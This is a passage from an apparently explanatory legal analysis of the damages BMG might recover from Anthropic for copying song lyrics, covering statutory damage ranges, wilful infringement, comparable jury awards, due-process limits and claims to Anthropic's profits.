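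BMG might then rely on the PiLiMi download of July 2022, if that included the song too. Anthropic could answer with *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit treated a series of similar infringements as one continuing infringement that began with the first act. BMG would reply that two downloads from different libraries, 13 months apart, are not a single series. Its reply would be stronger for later training, because training is a different kind of act from downloading. Section 412 does not mention CMI damages, so a late registration should not affect them.

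According to the House report, a work does not earn extra awards for having several owners or registrations. If BMG owns a quarter of a song and three other companies own the rest, the four do not each get $150,000 for the same infringement in the same case.

Other publishers are also suing over some of BMG's songs, including "Uptown Funk". Hong reports that Sony and Warner Chappell also allege that Anthropic torrented from LibGen and PiLiMi, so their suit could overlap with BMG's on piracy as well as training.

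Since these are separate actions, each owner could argue for its own award. Anthropic would object that it was paying twice for one work, and the purpose of the rule favours Anthropic. A judge can require other owners to join a copyright case, so Lee could require the owners of a shared song to join one case and divide a single award. BMG would then receive only part of the per-song figure for those songs.

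### How a jury would choose the figure

Section 504(c) refers to the amount "the court" considers just, but the Supreme Court held in Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television (1998) that either side can have a jury decide all issues relevant to statutory damages, including the amount. BMG has asked for a jury. The jury would decide which songs Anthropic infringed and whether the infringement was wilful, then choose an amount within the range for each song.

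The law has no formula for calculating these damages. In a case about 15 Mexican films, the defendants argued that the jury should tie its award to the films' market value. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument and upheld an award of $1,312,500, or $87,500 per film, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New Form, Inc. v. Tekila Films, Inc., et al* (2009).

Jurors may still consider what the owner lost, and Anthropic would stress how little BMG earns from one song in a songbook. BMG would stress deterrence. Hong reports that Sony and Warner Chappell already argue that even the authors' $1.5 billion settlement was too small to deter a company as valuable as Anthropic. A jury that accepted this argument might decide that only the maximum award would deter Anthropic.

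### What would show wilfulness

To prove wilful infringement in the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant knew it was infringing, or was reckless or wilfully blind. In VHT's case against Zillow, a jury found that Zillow had acted wilfully, but the Ninth Circuit overturned that finding in 2019 for lack of evidence, according to Stanford Fair Use's *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* Zillow had reasonably believed that the companies supplying the photographs held the necessary licences.

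Anthropic cannot easily say that about LibGen or PiLiMi because, according to Judge Alsup, it knew both were pirated. BMG probably would not have to show that anyone at Anthropic knew a particular songbook was in the download, since taking millions of files from a library known to be pirated looks at least reckless.

Anthropic's best answer to a claim of wilful infringement is that knowing a book is pirated is different from knowing that it is illegal to copy the book for training. A defendant who reasonably and honestly believes its copying is fair use is generally not a wilful infringer. Judge Chhabria later ruled that Meta's downloads from the same kind of library were fair use, which makes it hard to call that belief unreasonable. Anthropic cannot use the exemption that spares some defendants statutory damages altogether if they reasonably believed in fair use, because Congress limited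 it to nonprofit schools, libraries and archives, their staff, and public broadcasters.

What Anthropic's leaders believed in 2021 and 2022 will therefore matter a great deal. Evidence that they considered fair use and concluded that training was lawful would help Anthropic, while messages showing that they expected to be breaking the law, or did not care whether they were, would help BMG. Anthropic's later reluctance to train on pirated books "for legal reasons" is ambiguous, because a careful company might avoid a legal risk without thinking its earlier conduct was unlawful.

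BMG's December 2025 letter came too late to help prove that the downloads were wilful. But in the *Krypton* case, Feltner's stations aired 415 of the 440 infringed works after Columbia sued, which was strong evidence against him.

Wilfulness would be harder to prove for lyrics that Anthropic scraped from public websites, so a jury might find it only for the torrented songs. In that case, using the invented list of 40 torrented songs, the maximum would be $6 million for those and $13.59 million for the other 453. The total of $19.59 million is about a quarter of the headline figure of $73.95 million.

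### What courts have awarded per work

Earlier awards vary too much to be a good guide to what BMG would get, but they show that the maximum is far from guaranteed.

In *Columbia Pictures v. Krypton*, a judge first awarded $8.8 million for 440 works, or $20,000 each. After the Supreme Court held that the defendant, Feltner, had a right to a jury, the jury awarded $31.68 million for the same works, or $72,000 each. The Ninth Circuit upheld the larger sum. The count of 440 includes some episodes twice because two stations had aired them, though people often describe the case as being about 440 episodes. The jury awarded 72% of the maximum for wilful infringement, which was then $100,000 per work. The same share of today's $150,000 maximum would be $108,000 per work, or $53.2 million for 493 works.

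In *Capitol Records v. Thomas-Rasset*, record companies sued Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who had shared 24 songs through the file-sharing program Kazaa. Three successive juries awarded $9,250, $80,000 and $62,500 per song. The judge ordered the second trial because of an error in his instructions to the first jury, and the third because the record companies rejected his reduction of the second award. In 2012 the Eighth Circuit ordered her to pay the first jury's figure, $222,000 in all.

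In *Sony BMG v. Tenenbaum*, a jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a student, to pay $675,000 for 30 songs, or $22,500 each. The trial judge cut the award to $67,500 on constitutional grounds, but the First Circuit reversed the reduction in 2011. Another judge then let the full award stand, and the First Circuit affirmed it in 2013.

Like BMG's case, the two file-sharing cases involved copying songs with peer-to-peer software. But both defendants were individuals with little money who had shared recordings for people to listen to. A jury might be harsher on a large company, or more lenient if it thought Anthropic had used the songs for something useful.

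The awards against Zillow for infringing copyright in photographs were at the low end of the scale. A jury that found Zillow had acted wilfully awarded only $1,500 per photograph, or 1% of the maximum. After the Ninth Circuit overturned the finding of wilfulness, the trial judge awarded $800 each for 2,312 photographs and $200 each for 388 that Zillow had infringed innocently.

| Source of the rate | Per work | Applied to 493 works |
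|---|---|---|
| *VHT v. Zillow*, photographs not infringed innocently | $800 | $394,400 |
| Authors' settlement | about $3,109 | $1.53 million |
| *Thomas-Rasset*, final award | $9,250 | $4.56 million |
| *Krypton*, judge's award | $20,000 | $9.86 million |
| *Tenenbaum* | $22,500 | $11.09 million |
| *Krypton*, jury's award | $72,000 | $35.50 million |
| *New Form v. Tekila Films* | $87,500 | $43.14 million |

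The authors' settlement is the closest comparison because it concerned the same downloads, but the size of the class gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep the rate per work low. If BMG proved that Anthropic had wilfully pirated its songs, a jury could easily award several times that rate. But if BMG won only on web scraping, an award near the minimum would not be surprising.

Legal fees could add a good deal to a small award. Pregerson notes that in *Krypton* Columbia recovered $722,621 in fees for the first stage of the case alone, almost twice the $369,750 that BMG would get for 493 songs at the ordinary minimum. Lee would decide whether to award fees, and she could award them to Anthropic if it won.

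### Constitutional limits

A jury's award can fall within the statutory range and still violate due process, but only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". The Supreme Court applied that test in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), in which a railway had overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each. The Court upheld a $75 penalty payable to each passenger, more than 100 times the overcharge.

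The appeals courts in *Thomas-Rasset* and *Tenenbaum* applied that test and declined to use the stricter one for punitive damages. They let the record companies collect thousands of dollars per song for songs that sold online for about a dollar each.

The Ninth Circuit has been more willing to look at the total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a company had made about 1.85 million unlawful automated calls, and the minimum of $500 per call came to $925 million. The court said a total could be unconstitutional even if each penalty was lawful, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether this one was. Judge Martínez-Olguín had a similar concern about a verdict of many billions in the authors' case.

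Anthropic would have trouble making this argument against BMG. The total of $73.95 million for 493 songs is large because the amount per song is large, and Congress chose that amount for wilful infringement. Anthropic could also afford it. Its better hope would be to persuade Lee that the verdict was excessive on the evidence. She could then let BMG choose between a lower sum and a new trial, without deciding any constitutional question.

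### Actual damages and Anthropic's profits

Instead of statutory damages, BMG can claim its actual losses plus any profits Anthropic made from the infringement that are not already counted in those losses. It can make this choice at any time before final judgment. For songs that BMG registered too late, these are the only copyright damages available.

The authors had the same choice, and Fortune's *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in business ending damages* (2025) said they would probably rely on statutory damages because they were unlikely to prove lost sales. BMG would have similar difficulty, since Anthropic's pirated copies are unlikely to have reduced songbook sales. BMG would have a more promising claim for the licence fee it says Anthropic should have paid. It would need evidence of what a willing buyer would have paid, perhaps from the licences that Universal and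 others have sold to AI music companies. The fee would have to exceed $150,000 per song to be worth more than the maximum statutory damages.

Anthropic's revenue makes the claim for profits look attractive. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that revenue for that quarter was $17 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $73.95 million in less than ten hours. BMG Rights Management's complaint, filed that March, cited an annual rate of $14 billion, and at that rate the same sum would have taken about two days.

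But BMG can recover only profits that come from the infringement. By law, the copyright owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer has to prove its expenses and the other sources of its profit. The Ninth Circuit, however, first requires evidence that the infringement helped to produce the revenue, so BMG could not rely on Anthropic's accounts alone. Anthropic would also point out that it had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter.

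A rough calculation shows how small BMG's share might be. If each lyric is 400 tokens long, 493 lyrics come to about 197,000 tokens. Anthropic's 2021 research models were trained on 400 billion tokens. Dividing the quarter's entire revenue in that proportion would give BMG about $8,400, and newer models have probably trained on much more text, which would lower the figure. To match the statutory minimum of $369,750, the lyrics would have to be worth 44 times as much per token as the average training text. Counting tokens is a crude way to value training data, and BMG could argue that well-written lyrics are worth more than the average web page.
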